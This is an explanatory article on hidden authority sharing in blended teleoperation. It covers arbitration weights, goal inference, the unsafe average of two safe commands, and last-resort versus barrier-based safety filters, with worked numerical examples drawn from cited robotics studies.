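# Hidden authority sharing in blended teleoperation and robot safety filters

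## What does it mean for an operator and a robot to share one movement?

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot through a joystick, headset, hand tracker or similar device, often from a distance. In the simplest systems, the robot carries out each command as it arrives. Many systems now use software that changes the command before it reaches the motors. The software may pull the robot towards the object the operator seems to want, or stop it short of an obstacle. The operator and the software then share authority over a single movement. This sharing is hidden when nothing shows the operator that the software is changing the command, or when, or by how much.

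Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup, but aims slightly too far right. The arm curves left towards the cup without the operator correcting it, then slows as it passes the edge of a shelf. The operator closes the gripper on the cup and believes they controlled the whole movement, although the robot contributed some of the curve and all of the braking.

### From joystick to motor

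The joystick's deflection first becomes a velocity for the gripper, such as 10 cm per second straight ahead, called the operator command. Meanwhile, the robot's software uses recent joystick input and a camera view of the table to estimate which object the operator wants, a step called intent inference. It then uses that estimate to compute its own command, which would move the gripper to the cup.

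The blend is the first place where the operator's command can change. The controller forms a weighted mix of the two commands, so if the operator pushes straight ahead and the robot's own command points left, the gripper goes somewhere in between. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the weight on the robot's command rises with the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred. This kind of rule is called arbitration, and it determines "who controls what and when" (*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, 2025).

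The blended command then passes through a safety filter, which can change it again. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that watches a system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when they might otherwise end in catastrophic failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates the monitor that evaluates each proposed command from the mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. Some filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger, as in the slowing near the shelf. The *Realtime Servo* documentation for MoveIt, a software package for driving robot arms, describes a collision check that slows the arm as it nears an object. The motors follow the command that leaves the filter, called the executed command.

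Many systems have only a blend or only a filter, and some have no separate blend. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) contrasts blending, which combines the two commands in parallel, with a series arrangement, in which the operator's input is one of several inputs to the robot's policy and only the policy's output reaches the machine. Its example is a feller-buncher, a large tree-harvesting machine. A series design may have no single weight that shows how much of the motion was the operator's.

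Engineers disagree somewhat on whether a filter counts as sharing. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots in rough terrain, puts "safeguarded" teleoperation between direct control and shared control, because a safeguard neither infers what the operator wants nor works out a corrective path when it blocks a command. The distinction is fair, and it matters in practice because a blend can infer the wrong goal, whereas a simple filter doesn't infer one and can only be wrong about what is dangerous. But both make the robot do something other than what the operator asked, and an operator watching only the arm may not be able to tell which of them acted.

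### Sharing control and trading it

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot both shape the same movement as it happens, whereas in traded control only one of them drives at a time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces this distinction to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) includes it in the definition of shared control, which requires the human and robot to interact at the same time, in one loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal conditions.

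Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, built traded and shared control for a simulated telepresence robot, a wheeled camera that a remote user views through a headset. In the traded version, the joystick set the robot's speed and turn rate while the user held control by pressing a button, and the autonomous controller set them the rest of the time. In the shared version, the robot always followed its own controller, but the user could shift the planned path to the left or right and cap the speed. Across two experiments with 20 people each, sharing did not make navigation less efficient, but it did not significantly reduce users' workload. In an earlier shared design from the same group, the robot overrode people's input as soon as they stopped steering, and they reported a feeling of "fighting against the robot".

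With a button like that, the user knows who is driving because the user decides. In a blend, neither party has sole control at any moment. The distinction is less clear in real systems. De Winter and colleagues class automatic emergency braking as traded control, since the car briefly takes over completely without the driver's permission. A safety filter that discards the operator's whole command for half a second does much the same thing, though the system may share control the rest of the time.

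Whether sharing control is better than trading it isn't settled. Abbink and colleagues, who favour sharing, concede that solid evidence for its advantage is lacking, and they blame the way researchers, themselves included, have run their evaluations. After ten years of debating the question in front of students, de Winter and colleagues agree that sharing works better in environments of medium complexity and trading works better in simple ones. Their debate is about cars and one form of sharing, haptic shared control.

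Haptic sharing is hard to hide because the automation pushes on the steering wheel or stick itself. The driver feels each contribution, and the wheel's angle still determines where the car goes. Blending removes that physical link, so the stick stays where the operator holds it while the robot arm goes somewhere else. Unless someone adds a display or a vibration, the operator can judge the automation's contribution only from the robot's motion.

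The vocabulary in this field is loose. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to ROTEX, a German space robot experiment of the early 1990s. Some writers have since tried to distinguish the terms, for instance by whether the human or the system adjusts the level of autonomy, but the survey treats them as interchangeable. It covers 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 49 concern assistive robots, 46 general manipulation, 35 medical robots and 20 navigation, with drones, factories and space making up much of the rest. Input blending appears in 32 of the papers and traded control in 12. The newest systems blend the operator's input with the output of a large pretrained model. *SAPS* (2026), for example, uses a vision-language-action model, a network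 that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion.

Small samples limit the evidence in the survey. Forty-one of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means no formal user study, and the median among the others was 10 participants.

### What the operator may not see

A designer can leave an operator in the dark about three separate things: that assistance exists, when it acts, and how much it changes.

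PAL Robotics' *Assisted Teleop*, the manual page for a commercial obstacle-avoidance feature, describes separate signals for whether assistance is on and when it intervenes. Lights on the robot's base glow yellow when assistance is off and blue when it is on. By default, the software projects each joystick command one second ahead. If it predicts a collision, it stops the robot, vibrates the joystick and blinks the lights red. The operator doesn't need a separate display of how much the software changed the command, because the intervention is a full stop. These signals work only if the operator receives them. The lights are on the robot, which may be in another building, and the manual notes that the user may have to switch the vibration on.

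Scaling down an arm's speed is less obvious to the operator than stopping it. A single warning light would not distinguish an arm slowed by a tenth near a shelf from one slowed by nine tenths, since both are "assisted". MoveIt publishes a status code that other software can read, but this helps the operator only if somebody has built a screen that displays it.

Laboratory studies often hide only part of how control is shared. Belsare and colleagues told their participants which condition they were in before each trial, so everyone knew that assistance existed. One condition withheld the goal the robot had inferred, which an operator may find hard to infer from the robot's motion. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a tissue and a cup that lie in roughly the same direction. The most efficient path to the tissue also leads towards the cup, so an operator who wants the cup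 can't see that the robot has guessed wrong until the paths separate. A box drawn around the tissue on a screen would reveal the mistake at once, but it wouldn't show how much weight the robot's command has.

By contrast, Abbink and colleagues' first design axiom is that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting for the movement to reveal it. A blend with no feedback cannot meet this requirement, but experiments are needed to determine whether it therefore works badly.

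### Commanded, executed, believed

In a hypothetical reach for the cup, the operator commands 10 cm per second straight ahead, while the robot's own command has the same speed but points 30 degrees to the left. With equal weights the blend points about 15 degrees left, and near the shelf the filter halves the speed, so the executed command is roughly 5 cm per second at 15 degrees left. Afterwards the operator says, "I went straight for the cup and eased off by the shelf." The robot's logs contain the operator's command and the executed command, and subtracting one from the other gives the input modification. The logs don't record what the operator believes happened, so learning that requires studying the operator.

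Authority share is how far the executed motion would have followed the operator if the operator had asked for something else. It can be low even when the input modification is small. If the robot has nine tenths of the weight and both it and the operator are heading for the cup, their commands coincide and the input modification is zero. But if the operator had swerved, the arm would mostly have kept moving toward the cup.

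Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured these quantities separately in a study of 24 people using a robot arm. They logged the user's command and the executed command and computed the angle between them. They also asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." The joystick set the speed, and the arm moved only when the user moved the stick, even when the robot had full control of the direction. When the robot had that control, participants who pushed the stick caused the arm to move but didn't steer it.

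The questionnaire was meant to measure sense of agency, a person's experience of causing and controlling a movement or its effects. This is close to believed contribution but not identical to it. An operator might know that the robot supplies half the motion and still feel in control, so psychologists separate the feeling of agency from the explicit judgement of it.

Automation surprise is an automated action that the operator did not expect or cannot explain, such as the arm veering towards the tissue. Because it depends on what the operator notices, assistance that happens to match the operator's intent can go unnoticed for an hour and surprise them only when the robot guesses wrong.

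Trust is the operator's judgement that the robot will do what they need, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the operator lets the robot carry on or corrects it. Belsare and colleagues collected data on both, using seven-point questionnaires after each condition and corrective joystick inputs from the logs. The two measures can differ, and the behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Legible Shared Autonomy* points out that people keep pushing the stick even when the robot has correctly inferred what they want, because they cannot tell that it has. Experimenters therefore should not treat all corrective input as a sign of distrust.

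### Why a wrong belief matters

The operator who got the cup may overrate their skill and then take on a harder job, or the same job with a robot that gives no help. Long use of automation may also let manual skill decay. De Winter and colleagues list this among six pitfalls of automation but call the experimental evidence scarce, partly because a proper test would need one group to give up the automation for an extended period.

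A wrong belief also makes faults hard to diagnose. Clearpath Robotics' *Assisted Teleoperation*, a manual page for ground vehicles, lists a warning that the robot is in a collision state and cannot be driven until the user disables assistance. Without that message, an operator who doesn't know about the filter sees only that the robot doesn't respond to the joystick, and will reasonably suspect the radio link or the battery. Conversely, an operator who is used to being corrected may blame the assistance for drift caused by a failing motor.

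An operator may also expect help and not get it. In Clearpath Robotics' system, assistance turns off if someone presses a button on the joystick or if the software loses contact with one of the obstacle sensors. Each event produces a line of warning text. An operator who misses the warning and drives at a wall, expecting the robot to brake, has made a mode error, the human-factors term for acting in a way that suits one mode while the machine is in another.

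## How does a blending controller combine the operator's command with its own?

A blending controller infers a goal, plans towards it, weights its plan against the operator's command and sends the mixture to the robot. It repeats this loop many times a second. In the hardware trials of *SAPS*, which mixes joystick input with a pretrained model's output, the loop ran 15 times a second.

The mixing step is one line of arithmetic:

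executed command = (1 − α) × operator command + α × robot command

The arbitration weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the robot follows the operator's command exactly. At 1 it follows only the controller's command, although the operator's input may still influence which goal the robot infers.

The formula comes from *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), where Dragan and Srinivasa called the approach policy blending. They argued that earlier forms of assistance were already blends. A force field that pushes a robot away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α. A virtual fixture, which guides the robot along a preset path, mixes the operator's input with that same input projected onto the path. A system that takes over the grasp once the gripper is close enough has an α that jumps from 0 to 1.

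Their own system blended positions. A camera tracked the user's body and turned its posture into a desired arm configuration, which the robot mixed with the configuration it had computed for itself. Subtracting the arm's current configuration from both configurations turns them into movements without changing the weights, so the same formula works for velocities.

### Inferring the goal

The controller needs a list of possible goals to infer which one the operator wants. Many systems start with a fixed list of objects and positions. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build the list using a camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm divides the camera's 3D points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal. The method ignores the detector's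 labels, so mistaking a cup for a bowl doesn't affect the list. A wrong count could leave a goal off the list, and the controller would then be unable to infer it.

The simplest way to choose among the candidate goals is to pick the one nearest to where the operator's input currently points. Dragan and Srinivasa call this amnesic prediction because it ignores the operator's earlier path. Their alternative measures how much of a detour the whole path so far would be for each goal.

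Suppose the gripper started 40 cm from cup A and 60 cm from cup B. It has travelled 30 cm and is now 20 cm from A and 32 cm from B. The amnesic method picks A. But reaching A by this route takes at least 50 cm, which is 10 cm more than the direct path. Reaching B takes at least 62 cm, which is only 2 cm more. The route is a smaller detour for B, so B is the better guess. A method that uses the path so far turns this comparison into a probability by assuming that the likelihood of a path falls exponentially with its cost. If cost is path length in units of 10 cm and the cups were equally likely at the start, B is about 2.2 times as likely as A.

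Dragan and Srinivasa ran both methods on recordings of eight people teleoperating an arm, and the detour method identified the correct object for significantly more of each path. The test favoured the detour method because the target was always the farther of two objects, but they estimate that it would still do better after a correction for that. The method can fail when two objects are in line with the starting point, because a slight wobble makes it favour the farther one. Some people also moved the arm one joint at a time, which no model based on short paths would predict.

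Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, assign a probability to every goal instead of guessing a single one. Their method requires a model of how a person with each goal would use the joystick, which developers can learn from demonstrations. After each new input, the controller uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that make that input likely and lower the probability of the others.

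If the robot predicts that the operator wants cup A and moves towards it, a method that uses only the gripper's starting and current positions will count the robot's own motion as evidence for A and raise A's probability. Javdani and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by updating the probabilities from the operator's inputs alone.

Belsare and colleagues give each object a score with two parts. The first is 0.3 times the agreement between the operator's command and the direction to the object, and the second is 0.7 times a term that shrinks exponentially with distance. The robot's own motion can therefore raise an object's score by bringing the gripper closer to it. Nearness can also outweigh direction. Suppose the operator pushes straight at an object 80 cm away while another object lies 10 cm to the side of the gripper, at right angles to the push. With distances in metres,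 the far object scores about 0.61 and the near one about 0.63, so the controller would assist towards the near one. The researchers chose the two weights after a small pilot study, looking for settings that gave good assistance and still let people correct the robot.

### Planning and choosing the weight

Once it has a goal, the controller plans a path to it. The path can be a straight line, which is what Belsare and colleagues use, or a motion planner can compute one that avoids obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa note that the robot shouldn't necessarily copy the way people teleoperate, because it is meant to do what the user wants, which may differ from what the user commands. For example, an operator who moves the arm one joint at a time may zigzag toward a bottle, but presumably only wants to reach it.

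Choosing α is harder. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that it should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. In their experiment, confidence rose as the gripper approached the predicted object, following max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. They compared two ways of turning confidence into α. The timid version raised α gradually and levelled off before the robot had full control, while the aggressive version gave the robot full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. They concluded that α should also reflect the robot's confidence in the user, meaning how easy the task is for that person. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they added that α should even depend on the individual user.

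Belsare and colleagues cap α at 0.8 because earlier studies found that people like to keep some control and to be able to correct the robot. Under their rule, an operator can still let the robot drive by releasing the stick, which sets the operator's term to zero. The robot then keeps moving towards its inferred goal at a speed scaled by α.

No value of α suits every scene. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot following a recorded path past an obstacle that had since moved, with a scripted operator who pushed away whenever the robot came too close. He tried α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The largest value that avoided a collision was 0.1 for one placement of the obstacle and 0.6 for the other. This was a toy problem, but using the value tuned for the second placement in the first would have led to collisions.

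### A worked example with two cups

A gripper faces a table with cup A ahead and to the left, and cup B well off to the right. At first the controller treats the two as equally likely. The operator pushes the stick straight ahead, and according to the controller's model of operators, that push is four times as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. Bayes' rule gives

P(A) = (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

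For example, a rule could keep α at 0 while the leading goal's probability is below 0.6, then raise α linearly to 0.8 as the probability reaches 1. A probability of 0.8 is halfway between 0.6 and 1, so α would be 0.4.

Write each command as a pair of speeds in cm/s, straight ahead first and leftward second. The operator commands (10, 0). The robot's own command, aimed at cup A, is (6, 8). The blend is

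0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (6, 8) = (8.4, 3.2)

so the gripper moves about 21 degrees to the left of where the operator pointed. It also moves at 9 cm/s, although both commands asked for 10, because averaging two arrows that point in different directions gives a shorter one.

If the operator holds the stick still and the controller treats the next reading as new evidence, the odds for A rise from 4:1 to 16:1. The probability of A becomes 0.94, and α rises to 0.68. Although both commands are unchanged, the gripper now veers 37 degrees left, further from the operator's commanded direction than before.

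If cup A is straight ahead instead, the robot's own command is also (10, 0). The blend is 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (10, 0) = (10, 0), which is what the operator asked for. Any other α would give the same result, so the robot would appear to follow the operator's command fully whether its share was 0.4 or 0.8.

Even when the two commands differ, the operator can't work out α from the motion alone, because the executed command (8.4, 3.2) could also have come from an α of 0.8 and a robot command of (8, 4). An operator who notices the leftward pull can tell that something is altering the command and guess that cup A is the reason, but can't see the goal probabilities, the robot's own command or α unless somebody displays them. In a system like that of Belsare and colleagues, the operator would learn more by letting go of the stick, since the arm would keep moving towards the inferred goal.

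### Two safe commands, one unsafe mixture

The main objection to linear blending is that the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose a mobile robot is heading straight for a pillar. The operator steers right to avoid it, commanding (8, −6), and the robot's planner steers left with (8, 6). Either command would clear the pillar, but blending them with equal weights gives (8, 0), which drives the robot into it.

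Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the problem to the assumptions behind the formula. He treats the paths of the operator, the robot and any people nearby as one joint probability distribution and picks the most probable combination. One factor in that distribution rewards agreement between operator and robot, and falls off as a bell curve of variance γ. If a single bell curve of variance σ also describes the robot's own plan, the most probable motion turns out to be a linear blend with

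α = γ / (γ + σ)

With γ = 2 and σ = 3, α is 0.4, as in the cup example. The weight here has a meaning it often lacks in practice, because the robot's share grows when its plan is well determined (small σ) and when the robot need not agree closely with the operator (large γ).

A single bell curve has only one peak, though, and a robot facing a pillar has two good plans, passing on the left or on the right. Linear blending keeps just one of them before taking the operator's steering into account. Trautman would keep both, so that a push to the right selects the right-hand plan. He also criticises methods that use the operator's input twice, first to infer a goal and then again in the average. He calls this statistically unsound and argues that a plan that already accounts for the input does not need it mixed in again.

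The pillar argument seems right to me about geometry, but designers have a non-statistical reason for the second use of the input.

It guarantees the operator some direct influence when the robot infers the wrong goal. A cap on α has the same purpose.

Confidence in the goal doesn't prevent the pillar problem. The robot may be nearly certain that it and the operator are heading for the same doorway, yet the two may disagree about which side of the pillar to pass. A rule that ties α to goal confidence would then give the robot a large weight even though their commands conflict. If both steer to the same side, the average lies between two safe directions and is usually harmless.

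One response is to change α at such moments. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train an arbitration rule that gives the human more authority at decision points, where the robot has several ways around an obstacle or two candidate goals. The method represents each option as a probability distribution over directions and identifies a decision point when the combined distribution has more than one peak. The robot leaves the choice to the person and can resume helping afterwards.

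Another reply is that the operator can steer out of trouble. A theorem by Dragan and Srinivasa gives this limited support. It concerns a related failure, in which the two commands cancel and the robot stops. For example, if the operator pushes forward at 10 cm/s, the robot's command is 10 cm/s backwards and α is 0.5, the robot doesn't move. The theorem shows that some other input will always get it moving, unless the controller answers every possible input with a command and a weight that exactly cancel it, or takes full control and commands no motion. The theorem guarantees only that the robot can move, not that it will go where the operator wants, and an operator who doesn't know about the blend may not realise that a different push would help.

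*SAPS* acknowledges that its own blends can run the robot into an obstacle when the model steers around one side and the user steers around the other. It suggests that the user push directly against the model's motion to back the robot out. A designer can also keep the blend and add a safety filter after it to catch the unsafe average, but the filter then changes the command a second time.

### Helping before the goal is clear

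In the two-cup example, the controller gave no help until one cup's probability passed 0.6. Javdani and colleagues object that in a cluttered scene the robot may never be that sure of a single goal, even though some movements would help with all the possible goals.

Their controller has no explicit α. For each possible action it estimates the cost of finishing the task for every goal, multiplies each cost by that goal's probability, adds them up and favours the action with the lowest total:

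Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the robot's state, a is the candidate action and u is the operator's input. Q_g is the expected cost of taking that action and then acting optimally for goal g. The formula can include a penalty for departing from the operator's command. Solving the full problem exactly is intractable, so the method makes the simplifying assumption that the robot will learn the true goal at the next time step, which is the "hindsight" in its name. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues think people would find such movements frustrating.

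Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead, one 20 cm to the left and one 20 cm to the right, and let cost be the remaining distance. If the cups are equally likely, the leftward and rightward pulls cancel, and the robot assists straight forwards because both cups are ahead. If the left cup's probability rises to 0.8, the assistance points about 17 degrees left, compared with 27 degrees for a direct line to that cup. If the gripper instead starts exactly between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both. The assistance is then zero when the cups are equally likely and grows in proportion to the robot's confidence in one of them, much as in an ordinary blend.

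The operator can see that the arm advances even when no one is touching the stick. As one object becomes much more probable than the rest, the gripper also rotates to suit it, which helps the operator tell which goal the controller has inferred. The operator can't see the probabilities, though, and the early motion is easy to misread. An operator who sees the arm start moving might conclude that the controller has settled on one cup when the cups are still equally probable. In the user study, people finished faster and with less input than under a standard blend, but tended to prefer the standard blend.

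Maeda removes α in a different way. His robot follows a movement primitive, a path with a spring-like attraction to its goal. The operator's input pushes the robot off the path and the spring brings it back, so the motion at any moment reflects both. In a second version, the robot's plan pauses while the operator steers and resumes from the new position on release. Both versions avoided collisions in the two obstacle scenes that had needed such different values of α. However, the designer still has to choose the spring's stiffness, which Maeda relates to α for a robot settled at its goal, though perhaps this choice needs less precision. In his trials with people, the screen showed the path to the currently inferred goal, which a blend most often leaves hidden, but it didn't show how strongly the spring pulled.

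### The operator's input as evidence

Policy shaping takes this further with a series arrangement in which only the robot's policy drives the machine. A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, and here the situation includes the operator's input. Yousefi and colleagues put Javdani and colleagues' method in this group, along with a 2018 system by Reddy and colleagues. That system's policy, trained with deep reinforcement learning, receives the robot's state and either an inferred goal or the raw joystick input. It is meant to choose an action that performs well while staying close to what the person did.

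This approach is attractive because the controller never has to average two signals that may mean different things. A joystick push might mean "go that way" or "not so close to the shelf", and a policy can in principle learn to tell which from context. Yousefi and colleagues list heavier computation as a drawback, and say that users report less comfort with such systems even when the systems perform better.

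Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, built a learned policy of this kind that does alert the operator to large disagreements. They trained it first on 50 simulated movements per task, paired with synthetic joystick inputs that pointed roughly the right way. In use, the operator normally controls only the gripper's position, and the policy controls its orientation. At each step, the system compares the direction of the operator's input with that of the policy's action. If the two are within 60 degrees, the robot executes the policy's action. Otherwise, it pauses briefly, then follows the operator's input if the operator keeps pushing the same way.

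The operator sees a pause whenever the disagreement is large, and can then override the controller. A deviation of up to 60 degrees, nearly three times that in the cup example, produces no signal. The policy also retrains after every use, with the operator's overrides as corrections. This should improve the help, but the same push on the stick may produce a different motion next time, and the operator cannot see the revised policy.

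### Diffusion and pretrained models

Diffusion models offer another way to do without α. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, here robot actions, by removing the noise in small steps. *SAPS* cites *To the Noise and Back*, a 2023 paper by Yoneda and colleagues, for a method that passes the operator's action through partial diffusion. The controller adds enough noise to blur the operator's action without erasing it, and the model then removes the noise to produce an action that resembles those it saw in training. More noise leaves less of the operator's command, so the amount of noise has a role similar to that of α, although there is no separate robot command to blend with the operator's. The operator sees a modified version of their own movement, but not how much noise was added or what kind of behaviour the model was trained to produce.

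These methods were slow because removing noise takes many steps. SAPS credits a 2025 system called FlashBack with bringing them up to real-time rates.

SAPS itself returns to the 2012 formula and replaces the robot's planner with a vision-language-action model. It infers no goal, since the model acts on camera images and a written instruction. All the arbitration happens after the model has produced its action, so the same method works with any model whose actions developers can read. SAPS compares three rules for α, the model's weight:

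| Rule | No input | Operator pushes the same way as the model | At right angles | The opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal blending | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The cosine rule sets the model's weight to α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands, counting rotation as well as translation. A correction 30 degrees away from the model's direction leaves the model with more than 99% of the weight, so it has almost no effect, which a user might not expect. The operator's command gets half the weight at 90 degrees and most of it at larger angles. The rule nevertheless had the highest success rate of the three in the simulated user trials. Equal blending did worst there, probably because one task required people to push directly against the model for a long time, and two opposed commands with equal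 weights largely cancel.

An operator using SAPS can tell that the model is active by letting go of the stick, because the arm keeps moving. Telling the rules apart is harder, and the experimenters deliberately didn't say which one was running. The operator also can't see the lag in the model's planning. On hardware, the controller mixed in the joystick input 15 times a second, but the model made a new plan only twice a second, so for up to half a second a correction could be blended with a plan made before it. Once the operator opens or closes the gripper, the model cannot change it back for five seconds. An operator who doesn't know this could easily mistake the delay for a fault or for full manual control.

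Assistron, a 2026 system by Song and colleagues, combines the operator's command with its own inside the model. According to SAPS, it uses an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, automatically identifies the phases of a task that need human intervention, and feeds the operator's command into the process that generates the action. That process is flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network gradually turns random noise into a usable action, and the operator's command steers it along the way. In principle this answers the pillar objection better than averaging does, because the steering can draw the model towards one complete way round the obstacle. But the model's contribution is harder to inspect. SAPS can log the model's action and the operator's action separately and subtract one from the other, whereas when the operator's command shapes the action as it forms, a developer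 has to rerun the model without the operator to find out what it would have done alone. And if the system doesn't signal when it needs intervention, the operator has to infer from the arm's motion when their input affects the action.

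## How does a safety filter change a command before the robot moves?

The designers of a safety filter have to decide which commands it should let through and what it should send instead of the others, whether the commands come straight from the operator or from a blend.

### The safe set

A robot can be in danger before it touches anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on filters for aircraft, cars and robots, gives the example of a car that can no longer avoid hitting a wall because it is two feet away and moving at 100 miles per hour.

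They therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state includes speed as well as position. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The car is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

The safe set depends on what the robot can physically do. A hand moving towards a wall at speed v, with maximum braking a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 cm/s with braking of 100 cm/s², that is 2 cm. At this speed, the hand is safe 3 cm from the wall, but at 1 cm it will hit the wall even under maximum braking.

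Engineers can compute the safe set in advance, but this becomes very hard for robots with many joints. Alternatively, as the robot moves, the filter can repeatedly simulate an emergency manoeuvre from the current state and check that the manoeuvre ends safely. This method copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

### Taking over at the last moment

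A last-resort filter does nothing until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then replaces the whole command. *Safety with Agency* expresses the rule with a safety value V(x), which is the smallest safety margin the robot would ever have, starting from state x, if it did its best to stay safe from then on:

executed command = operator command if V(x) > 0, otherwise the fallback command

For the hand moving at 20 cm/s, V is the distance to the wall minus the 2 cm needed for braking. When the hand is 5 cm from the wall, V is 3 cm, so the operator has full control. At 2 cm from the wall, V is zero, and the filter brakes as hard as it can.

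The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works much like this. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn and the aircraft dived. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers wanted it to act late, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They counted any activation more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment as a nuisance.

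The fallback command doesn't depend on the operator's input, so if the hand is also moving sideways along the wall, towards a switch, a full stop ends that movement too. The filter can also chatter. It brakes, the robot returns to the safe set, the operator gets control back while still pushing at the wall, and the filter brakes again. A latched filter avoids this by keeping control until a release condition holds, such as a clear path or a reset by the operator. But the operator may then push the stick after the danger has passed and get no response.

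### Choosing the closest safe command

An optimizing filter looks for the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. At every control step it solves a small problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_op‖², subject to h(x⁺) − h(x) ≥ −λ h(x)

Here u_op is the operator's command, u is the executed command and x⁺ is the state one step later. The control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so it measures the remaining margin. The constraint allows one step to use up at most a fraction λ of that margin. If the operator's command already meets this condition, it is the closest acceptable command, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

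If a robot starts with a positive margin and loses at most a tenth of what remains at each step, the margin never reaches zero. A valid barrier guarantees safety in this sense. It often also shrinks the robot's working area, because a hand-designed barrier may exclude some states from which the robot could still have stopped.

### A hand approaching a wall

Suppose an operator commands a robot hand straight towards a wall at 20 cm/s and holds that command. An optimizing filter uses the distance to the wall as its barrier and caps the approach speed in cm/s at twice that distance in cm. At 100 control steps a second, this means λ = 0.02. A last-resort filter on the same robot can brake at 100 cm/s².

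| Distance to wall | Speed cap | Speed with the optimizing filter | Part of the command removed | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 40 cm/s | 20 cm/s | none | no action |
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s | none, but clipping starts just inside | no action |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s | half | no action |
| 2 cm | 4 cm/s | 4 cm/s | 80% | full braking from 20 cm/s |

With the last-resort filter, the hand moves at full speed from 10 cm to 2 cm away from the wall in 0.4 seconds, then takes another 0.2 seconds to stop just at the wall. With the optimizing filter, the distance to the wall halves about every third of a second, and the hand never quite reaches it. The hand slows hardest at 10 cm, at 40 cm/s², and more gently after that.

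The gentler filter acts earlier and for longer, but it may be harder to notice than a sudden full stop. At 9 cm it removes only a tenth of the command, and a person reaching for a wall would normally slow down anyway. An operator who wants to touch the wall will eventually realise that the hand isn't getting there, but by then the filter has been changing the command for some time.

*Safety with Agency* reports the same pattern from a driving simulator. The optimizing filter intervened for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% versus 19.7%), but its average input modification was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305). Arrows on the screen marked the corrections, so we can't tell from these figures whether drivers would have noticed the small ones unaided.

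An optimizing filter can also change the direction of a movement. Suppose the hand is 5 cm from the wall and the operator commands 20 cm/s towards it and 10 cm/s sideways. The filter halves the speed towards the wall and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the hand moves at 45 degrees to the direct line to the wall, instead of about 27. The operator sees the hand swerve along the wall and could easily mistake this for help in reaching something.

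### Learning the barrier

To check the constraint, a filter normally needs equations that predict the next state. The racing simulator in *Safety with Agency* gives no access to its equations, so the developers trained a neural network to estimate a function Q(x,u) instead. This is the smallest margin the car would ever have if it took action u now and then did its best to stay safe. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. V(x) is the value of Q for the best available action, and the constraint becomes

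Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x)

The developers set γ = 0.7, so an action must preserve at least 70% of the margin still achievable. The check uses no equations of motion.

At 20 cm/s and 30 control steps a second, the hand loses 0.67 cm of margin per step. The filter allows this until 0.67 cm exceeds 30% of V, which happens when V falls below 2.2 cm and the hand is 4.2 cm from the wall. With γ = 0, the filter would not intervene until the hand was 2.7 cm from the wall. The developers tested ten values of γ with an automated driver and found that higher values made the ride smoother but modified the driver's input more.

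The network still made errors after more than three weeks of training and 12.8 million simulation steps. When the developers searched all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's, safety was unsatisfactory, so they restricted the search to 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback action.

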